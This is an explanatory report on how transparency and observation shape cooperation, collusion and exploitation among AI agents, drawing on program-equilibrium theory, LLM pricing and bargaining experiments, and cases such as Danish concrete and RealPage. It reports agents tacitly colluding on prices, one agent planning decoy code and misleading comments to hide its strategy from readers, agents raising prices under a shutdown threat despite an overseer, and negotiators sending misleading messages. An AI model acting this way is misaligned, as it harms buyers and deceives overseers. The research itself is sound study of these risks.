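Information supports cooperation only if it reveals something about how a program will behave. On the brake platform, a label naming the AI model behind each supplier's agent would probably not do this, because the supplier could change the agent's instructions without changing the label. Testing an agent from the outside has a similar weakness. If an agent can distinguish tests from real orders, it can cooperate in every test and defect on real orders.

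### Eight programs that read one another

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out what happens when players choose from eight programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates |
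| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect |

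Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Some involve choosing programs at random with fixed probabilities:

| Group | Examples of what each player submits | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot; or CooperateBot ⅔ of the time and DupocBot ⅓ | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot ½, OBot ⅓, EBot ⅙ | 61% | 1.5 |
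| Full defection | DefectBot; or DefectBot ⅔ and OBot ⅓ | 0% | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least one in nine. It protects the more trusting programs by reducing what a defector earns. When an opponent submits CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot the rest, DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, which is no more than a cooperator earns. If the opponent submitted CooperateBot any more often, DefectBot would earn more than a cooperator.

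To find out which equilibrium might emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one that defected only against DupocBot and one that defected only against CupodBot, 97.5% of starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run of the original simulation, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot, DBot and EBot could easily exploit a population made up only of CooperateBot. DBot and EBot first check how an opponent treats a defector, so transparency helps them find opponents to exploit.

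For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave the programs a caution level, *α*. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least *α* to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew exactly what that opponent was. At a caution level of 0.8, it must be at least 80% sure that it faces such an opponent. Even DupocBot can then be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one of the unlikely defectors.

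The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes:

*t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N*

where *B* is the opponent's program, *S* is the signal, *H(B | S)* is the uncertainty that remains, and *N* is the number of programs. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency level of 0.48 means that the signal removes about 1.44 bits. The researchers used two types of signal. Behavioural signals tend to confuse programs that act alike, and code-based signals tend to confuse programs whose code is alike.

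Full cooperation became possible at these levels of transparency:

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled between programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

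A designer who wants to prevent collusion can't use this table to find a safe level of transparency, because the threshold depends on what the signal reveals and on how cautious the agents are, which the designer may not know. At a transparency of 0.5 and a caution level of 0.8, behavioural signals can sustain full cooperation but code-based signals can't, although both remove the same amount of uncertainty.

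The thresholds also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot must therefore prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails, and nobody knows whether it can do this within the search limit. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, there is no single threshold at the higher caution levels. Full cooperation is then possible in some ranges of low transparency, impossible at somewhat higher transparency, and possible again at high transparency.

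Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always widens the set of equilibria. More information can help a program detect defection, but it also changes the program's input and so may change what the program does. The results under the alternative assumption suggest that, at least by this measure of transparency, revealing more can sometimes make cooperation harder.

### What language models do with code and strategies

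Language models can read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

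In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after each of ten matches. The programs could read each other's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their scores, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponents where it helped. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which the other two exploited moderately. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others but didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

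The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. When the researchers used the scores to simulate populations, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while populations of either cooperative or deceptive agents were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents read each other's code much less after the first match, relying more on what had happened in earlier matches. The results therefore reflect the effects of both visible code and repeated play.

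In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to hide this method from anyone reading the code by adding a decoy function and misleading comments that made the program look simple. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but left out the decoy and the misleading comments, so a careful reader could still have worked out what it did. A more capable agent might carry out the whole plan.

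Agents can also publish their strategies in ordinary language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had one player, the dictator, decide whether to split 60 units equally with a recipient or keep them all. Each of nine strategies was a short document, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and applied the dictator's. Every strategy played both roles against every other strategy and against itself. These five show the range of results:

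| Strategy | Rule as dictator | How many of the nine shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that are too generous | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 1 | 40.4 |

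Selfish did worst because only Generous would share with it. Four strategies exploited Generous, including some that shared with more selective cooperators. The scoring made cooperation attractive because each extra unit was worth less than the one before. By sharing, the dictator lost 0.68 points and the recipient gained 3.43, so a strategy could share with five others to persuade one more to share with it and still gain. Glass found that taking would win if sharing were worth less than half as much to each player as keeping everything.

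Strategies meant to reward cooperation can still clash. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other because they had different rules for treating Generous. When two copies of Mirror meet, the rule "share if you would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for DupocBot, but here the outcome depended on the language model, which interpreted Mirror as cooperative. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's 81 decisions, so the results didn't depend much on which of the three read the strategies.

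Agents may know only that they are similar. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

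Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, so they would do better by cooperating. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores based on random noise, sometimes cooperating because of a score that revealed nothing about their opponent. The theorem on undetectable deviations, by contrast, describes what well-informed players can sustain in equilibrium. An agent that could fake a high score might exploit these models.

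### Can agents read the program that actually runs?

DupocBot is mainly theoretical. Its search for a proof would eventually finish but take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running them. A 2013 tournament accepted programs that could read each other's code. According to Glass, analysing opponents worked so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

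Reading a language-model agent is harder still. Nobody can yet prove how it will act in a negotiation from its billions of numerical weights, its instructions and the software around it. Checking whether two agents are exact copies would be easier, but Kundu and colleagues note that they would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two suppliers' agents would rarely match on all of these, and publishing the instructions could reveal a supplier's reservation price. It seems more practical for each agent to write a short program or strategy that others can read, as in the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and by Glass.

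In those experiments, the researchers also made sure that the published program or strategy decided the outcome. On an open network, a supplier could publish DupocBot but run DefectBot. Every deviation would then be undetectable, because the supplier could change the program it ran without changing the one it published. By Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, mutual defection would be the only outcome that players could sustain without choosing at random, even with the code published.

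A platform operator could solve this by running the submitted programs itself. That would make the suppliers' promises credible, including promises to keep prices high. An operator worried about price-fixing could run and read the programs without showing them to rival suppliers.

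## How observing past actions sustains cooperation and collusion

Agents that can't read one another's code can still keep to an agreement if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose the two brake suppliers' agents quote for a new order every week. Each could follow the rule "quote $100 until the other quotes less, then quote $95 from then on", which game theorists call a grim trigger. An agent that undercuts its rival wins the whole of this week's order but loses the higher profits of later weeks. This deters undercutting only if the agents learn of past quotes.

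### How patient the agents must be

Let *C* be an agent's profit per period while everyone keeps the agreement, *D* its profit while it breaks the agreement unnoticed, and *N* its profit after the agreement collapses, where *D* > *C* > *N*. The agent's patience, *d*, is the value today of a dollar earned one period later, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar earned next period is worth 90 cents now. An agent may be impatient because its owner needs money soon, or because the two agents may never meet again.

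Keeping the agreement forever is worth

*C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)*

Now suppose the other agents see a breach *k* periods after it begins and then punish it forever. An agent that breaks the agreement at all should go on doing so until the others notice, since the punishment will come anyway. It earns *D* for *k* periods and *N* from then on, which is worth

*[D(1 − dᵏ) + N dᵏ] / (1 − d)*

The agreement holds if this is no more than *C / (1 − d)*. Rearranging gives

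*dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)*

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains per period until the others notice, and the bottom is how far its profit then falls. With profits of *C* = 10, *D* = 18 and *N* = 4, the fraction is 8/14, or about 0.57. The patience needed rises quickly with the delay:

| Periods before the others see a breach | Least patience that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
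| 3 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.95 |

If the others never see the breach, *dᵏ* falls to zero and no agent is patient enough. For the brake suppliers, whose profits were $100, $150 and $75, the fraction is 50/75, so each needs a patience of at least 0.67 when it sees the other's quote after one week.

A platform operator can also use the condition to work out how long to withhold prices. With profits of 10, 18 and 4, agents with a weekly patience of 0.95 can sustain the agreement through a delay of ten weeks but not eleven. But a firm that discounts future profits by only 10% a year has a weekly patience of about 0.998, and could sustain the agreement even if breaches took five years to detect. Delay is a weak remedy against agents whose only reason for impatience is the interest rate. It works better when agents have short contracts, when they are told to maximise this quarter's profit, or when a rival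 may soon leave the market.

The derivation assumes that nobody knows when the dealings will end. If both suppliers know that the thirtieth order is the last, neither can punish a price cut on it, so both will cut their prices. Neither then has anything to lose by cutting its price on the twenty-ninth order, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order.

The threat must also be believable. It is believable here because an agent that expects its rival to quote $95 forever does best by quoting $95 too. For the same reason, agents that have never cooperated may go on quoting $95 however well they can see each other. Observation and patience make the agreement possible but do not guarantee it.

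### Secret cuts and mistaken price wars

Sellers often can't see a rival's price directly. In 1964, the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts are the main threat to a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices high. A seller can offer one customer a private discount, and its rivals may notice only that they have lost business.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add this uncertainty to the patience condition. If a rival detects each price cut with probability *ρ*, and punishment starts in the next period, the condition becomes

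*d ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))*

With the same profits as before, sellers need a patience of at least 0.57 to sustain collusion when cheating is certain to be detected, 0.73 when the chance of detection is one in two, and 0.93 when it is one in ten. A seller is more tempted to cheat when its rival is less likely to see it, so an agent that hides its prices makes its promises less believable.

The formula assumes that nobody ever suspects an honest seller. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped this assumption in a 1984 model. Their firms choose how much to produce and see the market price, but not one another's output. A low price could mean that a rival has produced too much or that customers want less. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for a while before they cooperate again. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody has cheated. The firms may all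 realise this, but cheating would become worthwhile if they ignored low prices.

A made-up warning signal shows how much damage false alarms can do. Suppose every agent sees the same signal, which appears with probability *q* after a breach and with probability *p* when everyone has behaved. If the agents punish forever, they need

*d ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C)(1 − p) + (q − p)(C − N)]*

With *q* at 90% and no false alarms, the least patience needed to sustain cooperation is 0.60. If *p* is 10%, the minimum rises to 0.67, and an agreement that everyone keeps lasts ten periods on average before a false alarm ends it. If *p* is 40%, no amount of patience is enough. Shorter punishments limit the harm from a false alarm, but they also do less to deter cheating.

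Publishing an average instead of individual prices doesn't necessarily create this kind of doubt. If four suppliers have all been quoting $100 and one cuts its price to $95, the average falls to $98.75. The other three don't know which supplier cut its price, so they can't retaliate against it alone, but they can start a general price war by all quoting $95. To hide the cut, the operator would have to round the average heavily, delay it, or include quotes that vary a lot for other reasons.

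### Cooperation that helps others

The same condition applies to agreements that a designer wants agents to keep. Suppose the bicycle makers' agents warn one another about faulty batches of brakes. Testing costs money, so each agent would rather read the others' warnings than contribute its own. If an agent earns 10 when everyone tests, 18 when it alone stops testing, and 4 when nobody tests, it has the same incentives as the cartel member above. If the makers can see who tested each week, a patience of 0.57 is enough to keep them all testing. If the platform shows this only every twelve weeks, they may need a patience of 0.95.

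The same applies to a supplier that agrees to maintain quality. If it switches to a cheaper material for its brake pads, and the customer can't tell until the pads wear down three months later, the supplier can weigh three months of extra profit against losing the customer.

The formula doesn't account for an agreement's harm to outsiders, so patience and quick detection help sustain cartels as well as useful cooperation. But a designer can choose which actions agents see. The platform could publish test records and late deliveries while keeping prices private. This will be harder where one record reveals both, such as an invoice that lists the delivery date and the price.

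Seeing contributions doesn't guarantee cooperation either, as the mixed results of Baltaji and Varshney's games showed. Agents could sustain cooperation when the condition holds, but they won't necessarily do so.

### What happened when prices became public

Publishing prices can make a cartel easier or harder to sustain. Rivals notice a price cut sooner, which reduces *k* and helps the cartel hold. But buyers notice it too, and if many switch to the cheaper seller, *D* rises and cheating becomes more tempting. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes the same conflict in the economic literature, where better information helps buyers choose but can also raise prices through collusion.

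With the earlier profits, publication can make the cartel easier or harder to sustain. Suppose that, before publication, sellers take three periods to notice a price cut, so they need a patience of 0.83 to sustain the cartel. If publication cuts this delay to one period and buyers don't react, the required patience falls to 0.57. If many buyers instead switch to the cheaper seller and *D* rises from 18 to 60, the required patience rises to 50/56, or 0.89, making the cartel harder to sustain than before publication.

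Publishing prices seems to have helped sellers of ready-mixed concrete in Denmark. In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices of these grades rose by 15–20% within a year of first publication. They found little evidence that a building boom or a shortage of capacity explained the rise, and concluded that publication had let the firms compete less intensely.

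Results were more mixed in Chile, where the government introduced online price disclosure for petrol stations in stages. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) used the staged introduction to compare areas before and after the change. Margins, the gap between price and cost, rose by 9% on average. They rose least, and in some cases fell, where consumers searched most for low prices. These areas also had higher incomes, so the policy may have cost poorer drivers more.

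Visible prices may also take years to produce coordination. From 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report the next day's price by 2 p.m. for a public website. Il Sole 24 Ore describes a study by Byrne and de Roos (2019) of 1.6 million prices from 687 stations. In 2009, the stations began raising prices every Thursday and cutting them by two cents a litre on each of the other days. Margins had been around five cents a litre before 2010 and doubled within a few months. Prices had been published for eight years when this pattern began, so publication can't have been the only cause, but it made a common pattern easy to follow and departures from it easy to see.

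Publishing prices has lowered them in other cases. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that supermarket prices fell after Israel required the chains to disclose them. Chains can send staff to check a rival's shelves, but shoppers can't easily compare the cost of a whole basket across shops, so shoppers probably learned more from the disclosure than the chains did.

These cases seem to differ in who learns something new and what they do with it. Luco's model varies the share of informed consumers and the time firms take to observe a rival's price cut, two quantities that work in opposite directions in the patience condition. His comparison of high-search and low-search areas is the most direct evidence because it covers one policy in one industry. The contrast between Danish concrete and Israeli groceries is weaker evidence because the products, buyers and sellers all differ.

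On the brake platform, each maker's agent already asks all four suppliers for quotes, so a public list of quotes would give the makers little new information. But it would show each supplier its rivals' prices. In that respect, the platform is probably more like the Danish concrete market than Israeli supermarkets. A list would help buyers more on a platform where asking for quotes is slow or expensive.

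### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can coordinate prices without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could do this. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Each situation was defined by both sellers' prices in the previous period, so the programs could react to each other's last move. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with several periods of lower prices before gradually returning to the earlier level.

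Such programs need long training before they set prices well, and a competitor can exploit them. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents, mainly running on GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't send messages. The researchers asked them only to maximise long-run profit, and didn't suggest colluding or reveal that the other seller was a computer program.

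The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. They charged more, and earned close to the maximum joint profit, when their instructions warned against actions that would reduce profitability. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also priced above the competitive level.

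Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about a price war helped keep prices up by returning to earlier points in the simulations and replacing an agent's notes with notes from other runs that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then chose higher prices. Agents also responded to the prices they saw. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a one-dollar increase in the rival's last price was associated with an increase of about ten cents in an agent's next price, compared with about two cents under the other instructions. This pattern is consistent with agents punishing low prices and rewarding high ones, although agents that simply followed their rival's price would produce something similar.

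### Hiding one agent's view of its rival

Keppo and colleagues tested the role of observation by hiding prices from one of two sellers. Both agents ran on a DeepSeek model with instructions to value future profits at a patience of 0.95. The product cost $1 to make, and the theoretical price was $1.47 under competition and about $1.92 under a monopoly. In the basic set-up, each agent could see up to 100 past rounds of its rival's prices, as well as its own prices, sales and profits. In another, one of the agents saw only its own records. The researchers ran each set-up ten times and also varied the agents' patience:

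| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see rival's prices | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one sees only its own records | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one maximises current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both maximise current profit | $1.47 | About 0% |

The patience condition predicts the direction of all these differences. It also predicts that when only one agent can see the other's prices, that agent should undercut, because its rival can't observe the cut. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the agent without price data settled on $1.60 and didn't respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices. The informed agent then settled on $1.55 and took more of the sales. Buyers gained, and so did the informed agent, at its rival's expense.

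The effect was smaller with a more capable model. When both agents ran on GPT-5-mini, hiding the rival's prices from one agent reduced the markup only from 57% to 42%, over five runs of each set-up. The effect reversed when Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion. Prices then fell to 29% below the competitive level when both agents saw everything, but to only 2% below it when one could not see its rival's prices. Agents may therefore need to see a rival's prices to compete as well as to collude.

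The researchers didn't run a test in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so the experiment doesn't show what a platform would achieve by hiding prices from everyone. They also didn't try giving an agent old or average prices. All of these tests would be more useful to a designer, who may want to treat all sellers equally.

A natural experiment with petrol retailers points the other way. After an antitrust case, one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that competition weakened and margins rose. The researchers' explanation is that a firm can become committed to its own price when it can't see its rivals' prices. Competitors who know that the firm won't react quickly to a price cut can rely on it to hold a high price, and may earn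 more by raising their own prices towards it than by taking some of its customers.

In both studies, a seller without data reacted less, but its rivals responded differently. The informed DeepSeek agent undercut a steady price, while the petrol firms apparently found it more profitable to follow one. The petrol study has the advantage of covering real firms and customers, so hiding prices from only one seller is a risky way to lower them, especially when that seller is large enough to lead the market.

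### Messages, more sellers and other remedies

Visible prices don't always lead AI sellers to collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) built a market in which five sellers and five buyers could post offers and see one another's. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. All the agents could also see past trades, and in some sessions the sellers could message one another.

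Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten of 30 rounds. With messages, they asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the margins of error overlap. High asking prices can reduce profit by putting off buyers, and the sellers' total profit was about $451 with messages and $613 without, but this difference was also uncertain.

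The results may differ from those of the two-seller experiments because the buyers in the double auction were agents that could hold out for a better price, there were more sellers to coordinate, and everyone knew which round was the last. Messages could help sellers coordinate by letting them name a target price instead of hinting at it through their offers. An overseer that read the messages reduced the average trade price to $86.24, but when the sellers' chief executive threatened to shut them down for low margins, they traded at about $96 with or without the overseer.

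The number of sellers also affected prices in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. With full price histories, three patient agents charged 36% above the two-seller competitive price, four charged 11% above it and five charged 3% above it. The five agents never settled on a common price. These figures understate the markup in the larger groups, because the competitive price normally falls as more sellers enter. Still, average prices fell from $2.00 with three sellers to about $1.51 with five, even though every agent could see its rivals' prices. Replacing one of two language-model agents with a Q-learning program also kept prices close to the competitive level, while pairing a large model with a smaller one had almost no effect.

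Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies with pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. None of them restricted what the agents could see of each other's prices. The results below are for the instructions that produced the higher prices, with seven runs of each remedy. On the collusion index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price:

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index |
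|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharging | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The penalty comes closest to changing what agents observe. The agents didn't know the penalty formula and saw only their profits after the deduction, so sustained high prices looked less profitable to them. In the patience condition, the penalty lowers *C*, the reward for keeping the agreement. The third seller had the largest effect, but it changed the market as well as the agents' incentives, taking customers from both agents and lowering the competitive price from about $1.47 to $1.38.

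Garra treats these results as exploratory because they come from few runs and only one model. But they suggest that an operator can weaken collusion without hiding prices, which matters where buyers need to see those prices too. No one has compared penalties, extra sellers and hidden prices in the same market, so it isn't clear which would work best or whether combining them would weaken collusion further.

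### RealPage and shared rental data

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared adviser without seeing one another's data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used landlords' confidential records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. Fortune (2025) reported that the landlords received daily recommendations, which they were free to reject.

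The department sued in 2024, alleging that RealPage and landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their prices. It also objected to software rules that overrode the usual calculation in ways that tended to raise rents, and to meetings at which landlords discussed pricing strategies.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The company didn't have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. A federal court in Tennessee has since approved separate settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

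Other cases continue. A group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ended their lawsuit (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Under the federal settlement, RealPage's software can use only public data and the landlord's own records to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on other landlords' private data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The existing models can't use any location more specific than a state, and future models trained on private data can't use any location more specific than the whole country. RealPage also can't survey landlords for new private data, and an outside monitor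 will check compliance for three years.

The patience condition suggests that the 12-month delay would do little by itself. A landlord that discounts future income by 10% a year would value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, well above the 0.57 needed to sustain an agreement with the earlier profits of 10, 18 and 4. The ban on using rivals' private data to recommend a rent and the limits on location probably matter more, because a state-wide pattern doesn't show which building has cut its rent. Landlords can still see one another's advertised rents. The settlement mainly prevents the software from basing its recommendations on the rents that tenants actually agree to pay, the same kind of price that the Danish authority published for concrete.

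## How visible plans and limits are exploited

Unlike collusion, exploitation takes only one willing agent. Suppose a bicycle maker's agent may pay up to $60 for a set of brakes that costs the supplier $40. If the supplier's agent can see the $60 limit and can make one final offer, it will quote $59.99, and the maker's agent will accept because saving a cent is better than having no deal.

### What secrecy costs

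Hiding the limit protects the maker, but the two sides may then miss a deal that would have helped both. In a standard model of this loss, the buyer's value, *v*, and the seller's cost, *c*, are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side knows only its own figure. They submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint between them if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask.

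Each side has a reason to shade its offer. In the linear equilibrium, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, the offers are

*bid = ⅔v + 1/12* and *ask = ⅔c + ¼*

wherever a deal is possible. To check the buyer's rule, suppose the seller follows its own. Its asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* slightly, it wins a few more deals, each worth *v − b*, but pays half the increase on every deal it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when *v − b = ½(b − ¼)*, which gives the rule above.

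The bid reaches the ask only if *v − c* is at least 1/4, which is $25 when figures are in units of $100. A buyer that values the brakes at $60 bids $48.33, and a seller with a cost of $40 asks $51.67, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. Sealed offers lose 44% of worthwhile deals this way, all of them worth less than $25. The average possible gain is 1/6 and the average gain achieved is 9/64, so sealed offers capture 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gain.

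The seller's power to set the price matters as well as what it can see:

| Rule | Possible gains captured | Buyer's part | Seller's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, each side knows only its own figure | 84% | 42% | 42% |
| Seller names one price without seeing the buyer's value | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Seller sees the buyer's value and names one price | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in what the seller sees. When the seller sees the buyer's value, all the lost deals go through and total gains rise by a third, but the buyer gains nothing. A platform judged by its volume of trade might choose that rule, but volume could fall once buyers noticed that they gained nothing from using the platform.

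In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can entirely avoid the loss from secrecy. Their theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, the two limits are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. If both sides are free to stay out, each acts in its own interest, and no outsider adds money, some worthwhile deals must fail. When both limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible rules achieve, on average, 84% of the possible gains from trade.

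Getting truthful reports is expensive for the operator. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither could then improve its own price by lying, but with a value of $60 and a cost of $40, the operator would collect $40 and pay out $60. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every scheme that completes all the worthwhile deals loses money on average.

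The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If every maker values the brakes at more than $50 and every supplier can make them for less, the platform can set the price at $50. Every deal then goes through, and nobody has to reveal anything.

### Language models that know the other side's limit

In December 2025, Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe that experiment and then test how ten language models bargain when they know more or less about each other. A buyer and a seller learned only whether a worthwhile deal existed under coarse disclosure, while both learned the exact value and cost under full disclosure.

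When the rules allowed only one offer and one reply, the results were close to theory. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 68.8% of the gains under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Both agents had the same information, so the exact figures helped whichever one could make a final demand. Counteroffers reduced this advantage for most models. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers that went first took 74.5%, though Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7%.

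Full disclosure also made GPT-5.1 more likely to agree, as the theory predicts. With four messages, its agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%. But disclosure prevented deals when three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, and 64.1% when they knew every value and cost. With full disclosure, sellers raised their markups over cost and most buyers lowered their offers. Probably each side aimed for the best price the other could accept, and many missed deals because they couldn't revise their offers.

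Knowing what the other side wants can still reveal better deals. In a game where agents swapped goods, knowing the other side's exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models when there were ten kinds of goods. With only two kinds, and therefore far fewer possible swaps, it lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum.

In another experiment, agents seemed to do worse when only they knew the other side's limit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of agents exchange messages and simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers took 70% of the gains when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and sellers took 68% when only the buyer knew them. The uninformed side took the larger share with all five models.

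The opening offers seem to explain this. A buyer that knew only that a bag of rice cost the seller between $1.20 and $2.10 might open near $1.20, even if the true cost was $1.80. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's real limit in about two-thirds of cases, so they started from a tougher position. Informed agents opened more gently and conceded more, although their messages were often misleading.

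Training can remove this gentleness, so it is a poor safeguard. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for profit. When the model was a seller that knew both sides' limits, it moved the price in its own favour by 35% or 47% of the total gain, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. A firm that trains its negotiating agent on profit should expect the agent to use any information it can see.

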